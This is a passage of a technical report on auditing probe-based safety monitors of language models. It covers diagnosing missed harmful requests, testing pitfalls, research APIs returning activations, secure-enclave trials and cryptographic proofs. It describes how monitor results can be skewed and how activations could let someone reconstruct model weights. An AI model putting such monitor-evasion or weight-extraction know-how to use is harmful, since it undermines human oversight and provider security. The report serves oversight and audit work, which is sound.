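If the monitor misses a harmful request hidden in a long document, the auditor can calculate a separate score for each token to find out why. High scores on the harmful passage but a low overall score suggest that the monitor combines the tokens badly. Low scores throughout suggest a problem with the training data or the choice of layer. Comparing a second probe on the same layer with one on a different layer can help the auditor tell these two causes apart.

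Scores for individual tokens can also explain false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows cases in which most probes flagged harmless discussions of game strategy because they gave too much weight to a few words.

The auditor needs the probe weights to calculate these scores from the activations, unless the provider supplies the scores directly.

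An auditor who has a linear probe's weights learns little more from gradients at the layer the probe reads. The gradient of the probe's pre-sigmoid score with respect to each activation is the matching weight, divided by the number of tokens if the probe averages over them. Gradients are useful for a more complex probe, or for tracing a false alarm back through earlier layers to the words that caused it.

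An auditor can test an explanation for a monitor's score by changing the model's activations. If they suspect that the monitor reacts to technical vocabulary, they can weaken the model's representation of that vocabulary in a layer before the one the monitor reads and see whether the score falls. Rewriting the request in plainer words often tests the same idea with much less access, so it makes sense to try that first. Changing activations is more useful for what the auditor can't easily alter in the text, such as whether the model represents the request as a test.

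Good results on all these tests don't establish that a monitor can withstand deliberate evasion, which specialists need to test separately under controlled conditions.

### How the test goes wrong

**Leaked test cases** make a monitor look better than it is, because it may have learned the answers in training. Public benchmarks are the most obvious risk, but training and test data can also overlap within a single dataset. In one that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. He reported results for the other 762 separately, and they were similar. An auditor who can't see the provider's training data can't make this check, and so has good reason to write new requests.

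**Moving the threshold after the test** lets the provider choose which errors to report. Choosing the monitor after the test has a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues used separate validation data to choose among 100 versions of each probe. The best version on the test data often did much better there than the one they had chosen, so picking a version after seeing the test results would have made the reported error rate misleadingly low.

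The criteria for passing need the same protection. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe had to beat simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas. An early calculation gave 13, but it accidentally omitted one baseline and contained a rounding error. The corrected figure was 11, so they reported that the probe had failed.

**Disputed labels** can greatly change low error rates. In the worked example, 20 false alarms among 20,000 harmless requests give a rate of 0.1%. If 10 of those 20 were really harmful, the rate would halve. If half of the 40 missed requests were really harmless, the miss rate would fall from 8% to about 4%. People should recheck every apparent error, along with a random sample of apparent successes so that the corrections don't all favour the monitor.

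Schwarz tested how much his results depended on his own labels by having GPT-5.6 Sol label all 900 requests without access to his. The two sets of labels matched on 94.2% of requests, and leaving out the pairs with mismatched labels changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02. Discarding difficult cases before a test is riskier. McKenzie and colleagues removed cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, which made the remaining labels more reliable but probably made the task easier than classifying real traffic.

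**An unrepresentative sample** can give error rates that are accurate for the sample but not for the traffic the monitor covers. In Gao's agent tests, a monitor that read only text had an overall false alarm rate of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms were in tasks involving Slack, the messaging service, where the rate was 14.3%. Two cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion about Slack, but they show how an average can hide a problem for one group of users. The harmless requests should come from a random sample of the monitored traffic, with separate results for each major product and language. If privacy rules prevent the auditor from reading that traffic, the provider can run the sample under the auditor's supervision and report the scores, although someone still has to check the labels.

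## Research interfaces that return activations but keep the weights

Structured access is one way to give an auditor activations without the weights. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, runs the auditor's requests there and sends back only the agreed results.

### From GPT-3 to research APIs

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses the title phrase for a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. Some controls limit who may use the system and for what, and others stop the user from altering the model or building a copy without the restrictions. One of his early examples was GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to approved users through a web page and an API without releasing the model itself.

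Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who receives the file can pass it on or strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Someone who can only use the tool loses access when the developer closes their account. Holding back part of the file doesn't work well. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces its text because they worried about offensive replies, but users could find substitute code online.

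Shevlane also suggested letting academics run interpretability tests on private models without receiving the weights. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than customers get.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to determine what a research interface should offer. They recommended a "research API" with output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and continued access to old versions. They left out activations because these were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. That was reasonable in 2023, but those reasons are weak now that providers use activations in their own monitors.

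Casper and colleagues described a broader arrangement, "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters.

### A working service for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, offers much of this access for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the Python library researchers use to reach it.

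Suppose a researcher wants to see how a probe scores 1,000 requests on Llama-3.1-405B, a model too large for most university computers:

1. The researcher writes a short program that names the model, the requests and the layer to read. The program multiplies the activations by the probe weights and marks the resulting scores as values to keep.
2. NNsight doesn't run the program yet. It records each operation and the point in the model where it belongs, which produces an "intervention graph". The researcher can catch many errors at this stage, using dummy data of the right shape.
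3. NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF routes the graph to processors that already hold the model. Each one has a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
5. The processors run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the recorded points.
6. NDIF stores the marked values, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

The researcher receives 1,000 scores without downloading the weights or activations. They could also get the activations by marking them as values to keep.

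Running the analysis next to the model also saves time. Petals, an earlier system, sends activations to the user's computer and back whenever the user wants to change them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF significantly faster for experiments that change activations.

NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts the service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which give users only black-box access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their design for proprietary models while keeping the weights secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced a remote service that returns activations to outside auditors.

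Engineering is probably not the main obstacle. By 2021 Anthropic had an internal system, Garçon, that let its own researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. The closest arrangements for outsiders are Anthropic's sharing of classifier scores with government testers and the on-site work described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability.

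### How much data leaves the server

In a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, each layer outputs 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 16 kilobytes for one layer or 1.3 megabytes for all 80. A million tokens take about 16 gigabytes for one layer or 1.3 terabytes for all 80.

The table shows what an interface would return for 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each, and what the auditor could do with it. "Recompute" assumes the auditor also has the probe weights.

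| What the interface returns | Size | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, all 80 layers | 1.3 TB | Recompute any probe on layer outputs; compare layers |
| Every token, one layer | 16 GB | Recompute a probe on that layer; train a second one |
| Every token, one layer, compressed to 64 numbers | 128 MB | Train a rougher second probe |
| One layer, averaged over each request | 16 MB | Recompute a linear probe that uses a plain average |
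| One score per token | 2 MB | Find the words behind a miss or a false alarm |
| One score per request | 2 KB | Measure error rates and the AUROC |

The averaged version is a bargain for one kind of probe. A linear probe that averages its token scores gives the same result if the server averages the activations first:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j \;=\; w\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\right)$$

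The auditor can recompute the score exactly from the average of the activations, which is a thousandth of the data. This doesn't work for the sliding-window probe that Google's team selected, because its score depends on the highest-scoring stretch of text, which can't be recovered from the average.

The provider could produce the 64-number version by multiplying each list of activations by a fixed matrix of random numbers. Texts with similar activations would mostly have similar compressed versions, so a second probe could still learn from them. But the auditor couldn't recompute the score from the provider's probe unless the provider had designed the compression around that probe.

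Raw activations soon take up more space than the model's weights. A test with 500 harmful and 20,000 harmless requests, at 1,000 tokens each, produces 336 gigabytes from one layer and 27 terabytes from all layers. The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. A download limit strict enough to stop someone copying the weights would also stop an auditor from downloading all the raw activations, so most of the analysis has to run on the provider's servers.

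### Whose code runs, and who approves it

The simplest interface offers a fixed menu of functions. The auditor submits texts and picks a function, such as "return the probe's score" or "return the average activations at layer 40". This interface is easy to secure, but the auditor can run only the analyses the provider thought of, and the provider writes the code that produces the answers.

Letting auditors run their own code removes that restriction, but it also lets them try to extract the weights, because their code can read the model. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive but acceptable for a company's own staff. NNsight is a compromise because its graph lists the operations before anything runs, so a server could reject any it doesn't allow.

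NDIF's current safeguards would not be enough for a model whose weights must stay secret. Its users work with a copy of the weights, which prevents them from interfering with other people's experiments but doesn't hide the values. A provider would have to block any operation that saves weights and limit the size of the results, because a program could disguise weights as scores. If results were limited to one 16-bit score for each of 20,500 requests, a cheating auditor could extract at most 41 kilobytes, a negligible part of a 140-gigabyte model.

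Someone also has to approve each analysis. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the nonprofit OpenMined set up this process with the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wanted to test whether Dailymotion's recommendations favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data and submitted it with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

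In OpenMined's deployments up to then, the owner could refuse any question. An auditor shouldn't accept that for a safeguard audit, because a provider could refuse the analysis that would expose a weak monitor. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's research, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme. A simpler fix is to agree on the permitted operations before the audit starts and let the auditor publish a list of refusals.

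The provider wants a log of every query to spot attempts to extract the model, and the auditor wants one as evidence of what the test covered. But a full log contains the auditor's test requests, and the provider could train its monitor on them. The contract could forbid that and set a date for deleting the text of the requests. After that, the provider could keep only the query volumes, the operations and a digital fingerprint of each request.

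### What activations reveal about a model

Raw activations give away the model's dimensions immediately. The length of each list is the model's width, and the number of lists per token is its number of layers. For a standard design, a common rule of thumb puts the number of weights at about 12 times the number of layers times the width squared:

$$12 \times 80 \times 8{,}192^2 \approx 64 \text{ billion}$$

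This is close to the true figure of 70 billion. The rule fails for models that use only some of their weights on each token, so it may be less informative about a current frontier model.

Even output probabilities can reveal the width. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of activations by a large table of weights to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens, each list of five scores is a mixture of the same two columns of the table. Someone who collects many such lists will find that only two are independent and the rest are combinations of those two. The number of independent lists reveals a real model's width in the same way. Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the scores up to an added constant, which changes the count by at most one.

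This has worked on a commercial model. Charnock and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) as showing that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Carlini and colleagues extracted only part of the model.

Recovering the weights is possible in principle if the attacker sees the numbers on both sides of a multiplication. Suppose one step multiplies its input by a two-by-two table of weights. The input (1, 0) returns the table's first column and (0, 1) returns the second. Other inputs work too, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. With the inputs and outputs arranged as the columns of two tables $X$ and $Y$, the weights are

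$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

Recovering an 8,192 by 8,192 table of weights takes 8,192 independent inputs, which nine requests of 1,000 tokens could supply. Bucknall and Trager probably mean something like this when they write that comprehensive access to activations lets someone approximate the weights "without significant difficulty". They don't describe a demonstration on a large model.

The risk that an attacker could reconstruct the weights depends heavily on how many layers' activations the interface returns. Probes usually use the outputs of whole layers, and each layer applies several multiplications and non-linear steps to the previous layer's output. An attacker who has the outputs of every layer can train an imitation of each layer separately. With only the output of layer 40, the attacker would have to imitate the first 40 layers all at once, which is much harder. Returning only one layer's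 outputs, or their averages, therefore removes most of the reconstruction risk, though the activations could still help a competitor train an imitation of the model.

### Limits, contracts and how far they go

A limit on downloads is the simplest protection. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposes setting the limit so low relative to the model's size that copying the weights would take many months even if all users combined their bandwidth. At one gigabyte a day, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take 140 days, and copying a model with a trillion weights would take about five and a half years. The same limit would allow downloads of averaged activations for 61,000 requests a day, but raw activations from one layer for only 61 requests of 1,000 tokens each.

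A thief could cut the time needed from 140 days to 35 by stealing a copy with each weight rounded to four bits, which often works nearly as well. Someone training a model to imitate the original doesn't need its weights at all. The provider should therefore also limit the number of queries, return activations for only a sample of tokens, and look for unusual patterns, such as requests that cover every subject evenly.

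*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists further controls, including accounts that expire automatically, security checks on the evaluator's staff, and contracts that require the evaluator to destroy data and forbid it from collecting outputs to train another model. Contracts can't prevent a leak, but an audit firm that depends on its reputation has strong reasons to comply with them.

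### Providers' reasons for refusing

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with Google's support and after workshops that included AI companies. They rate read access to a model's internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure, and ordinary queries as medium risk for theft and low risk for accidental exposure.

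The rating covers weights, architecture and activations together, and the main danger it describes is someone copying the weights directly, so a provider can't use it to judge how risky it would be to return one layer's averages. The incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite didn't involve shared activations either. In 2023 Meta gave the LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights appeared on a file-sharing network, which is a reason to give auditors an interface rather than the files. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of imitating its models through mass querying, which requires only outputs.

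*AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, also raises concerns about trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. The concern about trade secrets is partly right, because an auditor who learns a model's width will still know it after the audit, whatever the contract says. One researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought that any useful interface to a model's internals would reveal a lot about its architecture. Another thought it might be possible to map where a model processes something without revealing the actual numbers. For a monitor audit, the provider can often avoid the problem by returning scores or running the auditor's probe on its own servers.

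Misuse is a more serious concern, because attackers could use what an auditor sees. The usual proposal is to give this access to a few vetted auditors for a limited time and have them report weaknesses to the provider before publishing. That works for a professional audit, but it would exclude most of the academics and campaign groups that can test a product from outside.

Cost is a stronger objection. Bucknall and Trager note that a research API uses computing power and gives intruders one more system to attack. A provider would also have to maintain old model versions and pay staff to review queries. But the provider already has to copy activations to its own probe, so returning the probe's scores to an auditor should cost little. A full NNsight-style service would be a much larger project, and *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do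 with models may widen in the meantime.

### Trusting what the interface returns

With an open model, a researcher who doubts the activations NDIF returns can download the weights, run the same request and compare the results. Outside auditors can't do this for Claude or Gemini, because the weights aren't public. They have to trust that the provider ran the right request and did not fabricate the activations, and that the model behind the interface is the one customers use.

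Even an honest provider's research API could differ from the deployed system. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a research API could share the commercial service's servers or run separately, and they think separation may be preferable where security needs to be tighter. But a separate service might still run last month's model after an update, round numbers differently to save memory, or load an older probe. Any of these could change scores near the threshold.

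Mozilla recommends clear and accurate version labels, which would catch some honest mistakes. Comparing the interface's replies with the public product's could catch others, but might miss a changed probe or threshold. Beers and Toner mention future designs that would stop an owner from swapping the audited model for another. Until auditors can verify what an interface ran, for instance through a statement signed by the hardware, they should report the error rates as those of the system the provider supplied for testing.

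## Secure enclaves for running an audit

A secure enclave can reduce how much an auditor has to trust a provider's interface, and it can hide the test requests from the provider. The enclave is hardware that runs a program in isolation, so the machine's owner cannot read or alter the program. The provider loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and the enclave outputs only the results they have agreed to release.

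Providers have uses for secure enclaves besides audits. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for answering customers' requests inside enclaves to protect the customers' data, the model or both.

### How an enclave works

Recent enclaves, such as those built on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold an entire operating system. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism in detail.

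To isolate an enclave's memory, the chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave stores there. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

**Measurement.** Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software does. The firmware measures the operating system, which measures the layer above it, and so on up to the audit program. A common way to chain the fingerprints is

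$$m_k = H\big(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(\text{layer}_k)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. A change to any layer therefore changes the final value. Files that the program loads later are outside this chain, so an audit program has to hash the monitor's threshold and probe weights itself.

**Attestation.** The chip signs a report of the measurements with a secret key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. The auditor sends a random number that the signed report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The auditor encrypts data to that key so that only this enclave can read it.

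The provider sends the model encrypted and releases the decryption key only if the measurements match the approved software. NVIDIA notes that this exchange typically happens once, at startup, and does not slow down later requests.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that copied the auditor's requests to the provider would get a valid attestation too. Both sides therefore need to read the source code, build it themselves and get the same hash. If they can't, they know only that the enclave is running some fixed program.

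### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a provider claims that its monitor flags at least 90% of cyberattack requests. The auditor has written 500 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones, and doesn't want the provider to see them. An audit along the lines that Trask and colleagues describe would go like this:

1. The provider supplies a mock model with the same inputs and outputs as the real one, and the auditor writes the test program using the mock.
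2. Both sides review the program and agree on what may leave the enclave, such as the number of flags for each kind of request.
3. One side launches the enclave, and both check its attestation.
4. The provider sends in the weights, the probe and the threshold, and the auditor sends in the requests, all encrypted.
5. The program runs each request through the model, passes the activations to the probe and compares the score with the threshold.
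6. The enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Inside the enclave, the approved program feeds the auditor's own request to the model. This would prevent the kind of deception in Goyal and colleagues' false-report task, where a developer secretly ran the model on a different input. The auditor could also train a second probe inside the enclave, so the raw activations would never have to leave.

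The released results should carry a signature that covers the hashes of the model, the monitor, the test program and the requests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing such signed results in a public log. Attestation alone does not stop a provider from running the audit many times and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that one AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. If every run had to be logged publicly, anyone could count the attempts.

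The software that runs a model may contain trade secrets, which makes the code review harder. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side redact parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the auditor's requests, but hidden code could still use approved functions to compute a misleadingly good score. In a safeguard audit, the code that computes the probe's score and applies the threshold should stay visible.

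### Three sets of trials

In 2024 OpenMined tested an enclave audit with staff from the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic, using PySyft, its software for working with private data. The test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time.

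In the trial, two organisations jointly approved a computation and ran it on an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU (the type of processor that runs most large models) with enclave support. The trial didn't show that either would trust the method with real secrets. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a provider would normally want to hide.

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge developed the protocol further but used even more limited hardware. Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, so they used Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to four bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

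The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with processors without an enclave. Most of the difference came from not using a GPU, and the team expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

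Google DeepMind announced the first trials with a proprietary model on 27 August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, which came from a reserve held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons and which no model had processed before. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

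That is real progress, since both sides had something to lose. But Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined and AVERI, disclose three weaknesses:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

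An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that runs the computers. In these trials, that company was Google, which also owned the model under test and vouched for the enclave. AVERI therefore had to trust Google much more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests, though probably less than if it had sent the prompts through an ordinary account.

| Trial | Model | Test material | Did the auditor get activations? | Did it test a deployed safeguard? |
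|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology dataset | No | No |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits | 1,500 public benchmark prompts | No | No |
| AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unused MLCommons prompts | No | No |
| Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private prompts on local harms | No | No |

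All four trials were black-box tests, in which someone scored the model's responses to prompts. The Gemini trials come closest to a safeguard audit, because a harmful reply would have counted against the model's refusal training. But Trask and colleagues describe a setup with no probe, filter or other monitor, and they report no scores. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the purpose was to keep test questions away from the model before the test.

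### Capturing activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked on audits of model internals. In an early paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that outside evaluators need to examine models' internals and considered how to make that secure. The later design puts an instrumented copy of the model in an enclave. The auditor can capture activations, steer the model, take gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token. A separate layer of controls restricts and records what leaves the enclave.

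*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes the same combination and describes three ways to host it, each spreading trust differently among the parties. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the layer that would give auditors internal signals without exposing the weights still has to be built and tested.

Pour Demain has since tried out part of the design. It ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in an enclave, using a platform from the company Tinfoil. It captured the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Tinfoil's post on the test, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), puts the extra running time at 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model in an enclave.

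In the post's breakdown, however, GLM-5.1's figure is 33.4%. The 38.3% appears to belong to another model, which the post doesn't name. The times below are for that model.

| Setup | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Extra time | Extra time, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Shortcut off, no capture | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
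| Shortcut off, activations captured | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The gap arises because the vllm-lens tool can't use CUDA graphs, a shortcut that serving software normally uses. A GPU waits for the computer's main processor to send it instructions, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. With CUDA graphs, the software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies out the activations by running a small piece of Python code after each layer, and a replayed recording skips that code. The tool therefore has to turn recording off and send every instruction separately.

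An enclave makes each of those instructions take longer, because everything that passes between the main processor and the GPU has to go through an encrypted staging area. Calculations inside the GPU still run at full speed. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that one instruction on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips took 26 microseconds with an enclave and 7.4 without. With 500 instructions per token, the difference could add up to 9.3 milliseconds per token. With a recording, the difference would be about 0.02 milliseconds. On chips of the H200's generation, an enclave roughly doubles the time an instruction takes.

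Turning off the recording slows an audit more than the enclave does. It made the unnamed model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, and the enclave then added 38% to that longer running time. If each request took as long as the runs in the table, 20,500 test requests run one after another would take about 9 hours with capture alone and 12 with capture in an enclave, both of which are practical for an audit.

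Checking a known probe should involve less overhead than open-ended research. A probe's arithmetic is the same every time, so engineers could include it in the recording. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest recording every layer except the ones the auditor is reading. A monitor that scores only the user's message needs one pass over the text, whereas generating a reply takes a pass for every token.

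The overhead is not always 5% to 7% either. Verma and Drean found overheads from about 1%, with software adapted to enclaves, to over 100%, when a B300 or H200 system handled few requests at once. Phala, which also sells enclave hosting, reports losses of 13% to 25% on the B300. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the H100 and report no measurement of their own. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a notice for an event held with Pour Demain in November, advertises "5–7% extra inference time" on a model of 744 billion weights. That matches the result for ordinary serving, but an audit that captures activations with current tools would add several times that overhead.

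Pour Demain's trial shows that an auditor can extract activations from a very large model running in an enclave with tolerable overhead. The trial used a public model, so no provider risked anything, and it didn't test a monitor. The event notice also mentions a proposal for a European pilot.

### Hardware flaws and the chip maker

All of an enclave's guarantees depend on the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracted it could sign a false attestation for a program that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same memory and can let an attacker reach protected data. Manufacturers respond with updates, and an auditor can reject a chip whose attestation shows an outdated version, but neither measure helps against a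 flaw nobody has reported yet.

Physical access makes many attacks easier, so it matters who hosts the machine. A provider that runs the audit in its own data centre has the best opportunity to tamper with the enclave and a motive to do it. An independent cloud company would be a safer host, and the provider could still protect its weights by checking the enclave's attestation before releasing the key that decrypts them.

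The protection also depends partly on the chip generation. Verma and Drean report that H200-generation GPUs don't encrypt the links between GPUs in enclave mode, although the newer Blackwell chips do. In a setup like Pour Demain's, anyone able to tap unencrypted links could read the activations passing between GPUs.

Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software on its chips are secret. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud company and the manufacturer to collude, which seems unlikely for a commercial audit. Rival governments might not accept that assumption. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that records network traffic and reruns random samples of the work on isolated machines, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

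Running the same audit on two manufacturers' chips makes the results harder to forge but makes a leak more likely, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. Suppose each type of enclave has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other. A cheat would have to break both to forge matching results, and the chance that both are broken is 0.25%. But one broken enclave is enough to leak the model or the test requests, and the chance that at least one is broken is 9.75%. An auditor might accept the added risk of a leak for a small probe and a set of disposable requests, but a provider would be unlikely to accept it for its model's weights.

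### Exploring a model with approved code

Enclaves suit an auditor who knows in advance what to measure. Measuring an error rate at a fixed threshold takes one program, which both sides can review once. Finding out why a monitor misses certain requests can take many rounds of approval, because the auditor chooses each analysis after seeing the last result. At 28 minutes per approval, as in the 2024 trial, 40 rounds would take almost 19 hours of joint meetings. Real reviews could take much longer. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review rather than computing.

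One solution is to approve a set of operations instead of each program. NDIF's interface could do this with its lists of steps. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggested combining enclaves with NNsight, partly to hide the model's architecture from the auditor.

Another option is to approve an AI auditor. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language-model agent runs in an enclave and examines a company's private code, logs and documents on behalf of an outsider who never sees them. Everyone can inspect the agent's source code, and the agent retains nothing after each session. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes a similar system using an open model, including repeated checks on a lab's internal practices.

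This could suit the coverage and response claims, where the evidence is in logs that a provider won't hand over. But in *Agentic Witnessing*, the agent reads the material through tools on the company's own hardware, and attesting the agent wouldn't by itself reveal that the company had left out an unfavorable log. An AI auditor can also miss evidence. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the investigator ignored a useful clue.

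### Models that don't fit

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation, so Pour Demain's eight-GPU trial is a clear advance. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of eight H200s, about 1,130 gigabytes. A model with two trillion weights would need several such eight-GPU machines.

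Trask and colleagues expect to need clusters of enclaves for frontier models, and describe this as future work. Clusters also bring a new risk of leaks, because the timing of messages between machines could reveal something about the model's design even if the machines encrypt them.

Some providers also use chips that may not support enclaves. After a workshop in October 2025, elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support them. A provider that serves customers from such chips would have to move the model to other hardware for the audit. The auditor should then compare a sample of scores from both kinds of chip, because the chips may round numbers differently.

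### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider would publish a hash of the weights. For each test request, it would return the monitor's score and a proof that a model with that hash produces it. The auditor could check the proof without trusting the provider or any chip maker. But the provider has to run the request itself to make the proof, so in this simple form it sees the auditor's tests.

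The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs with large models. Schnabl and colleagues say zero-knowledge methods for machine learning are orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach. A thousandfold slowdown, for example, would turn a nine-hour audit into one lasting about a year. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes such proofs as a tentative "plan B" in case they mature.

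Proving only the probe's part of the calculation should take far less computation than proving all of it, because a probe needs few operations. The proof would show that the provider applied the right probe weights and threshold to a given set of activations, but not that those activations came from the auditor's request, which is the harder of the two to check without an enclave.

Other cryptographic methods reduce the auditor's workload. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) deals with claims about averages, such as the share of generated test cases on which a model meets some criterion. To support a claim to within a margin $g$, the provider evaluates a number of cases proportional to $1/g^2$, and the auditor checks a number proportional to only $1/g$. For a margin of one percentage point, this is roughly 10,000 cases for the provider and 100 for the auditor, ignoring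 constant factors. The reduction would be most useful where people have to judge each case. The auditor still needs a trustworthy way to run the model on the cases they check, and an enclave could provide it.

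## Checking that the tested monitor is the one running on live traffic

Error rates measured in an audit apply to users only if the service uses the same model, probe and threshold as the test (the identity claim) and no traffic bypasses them (the coverage claim).

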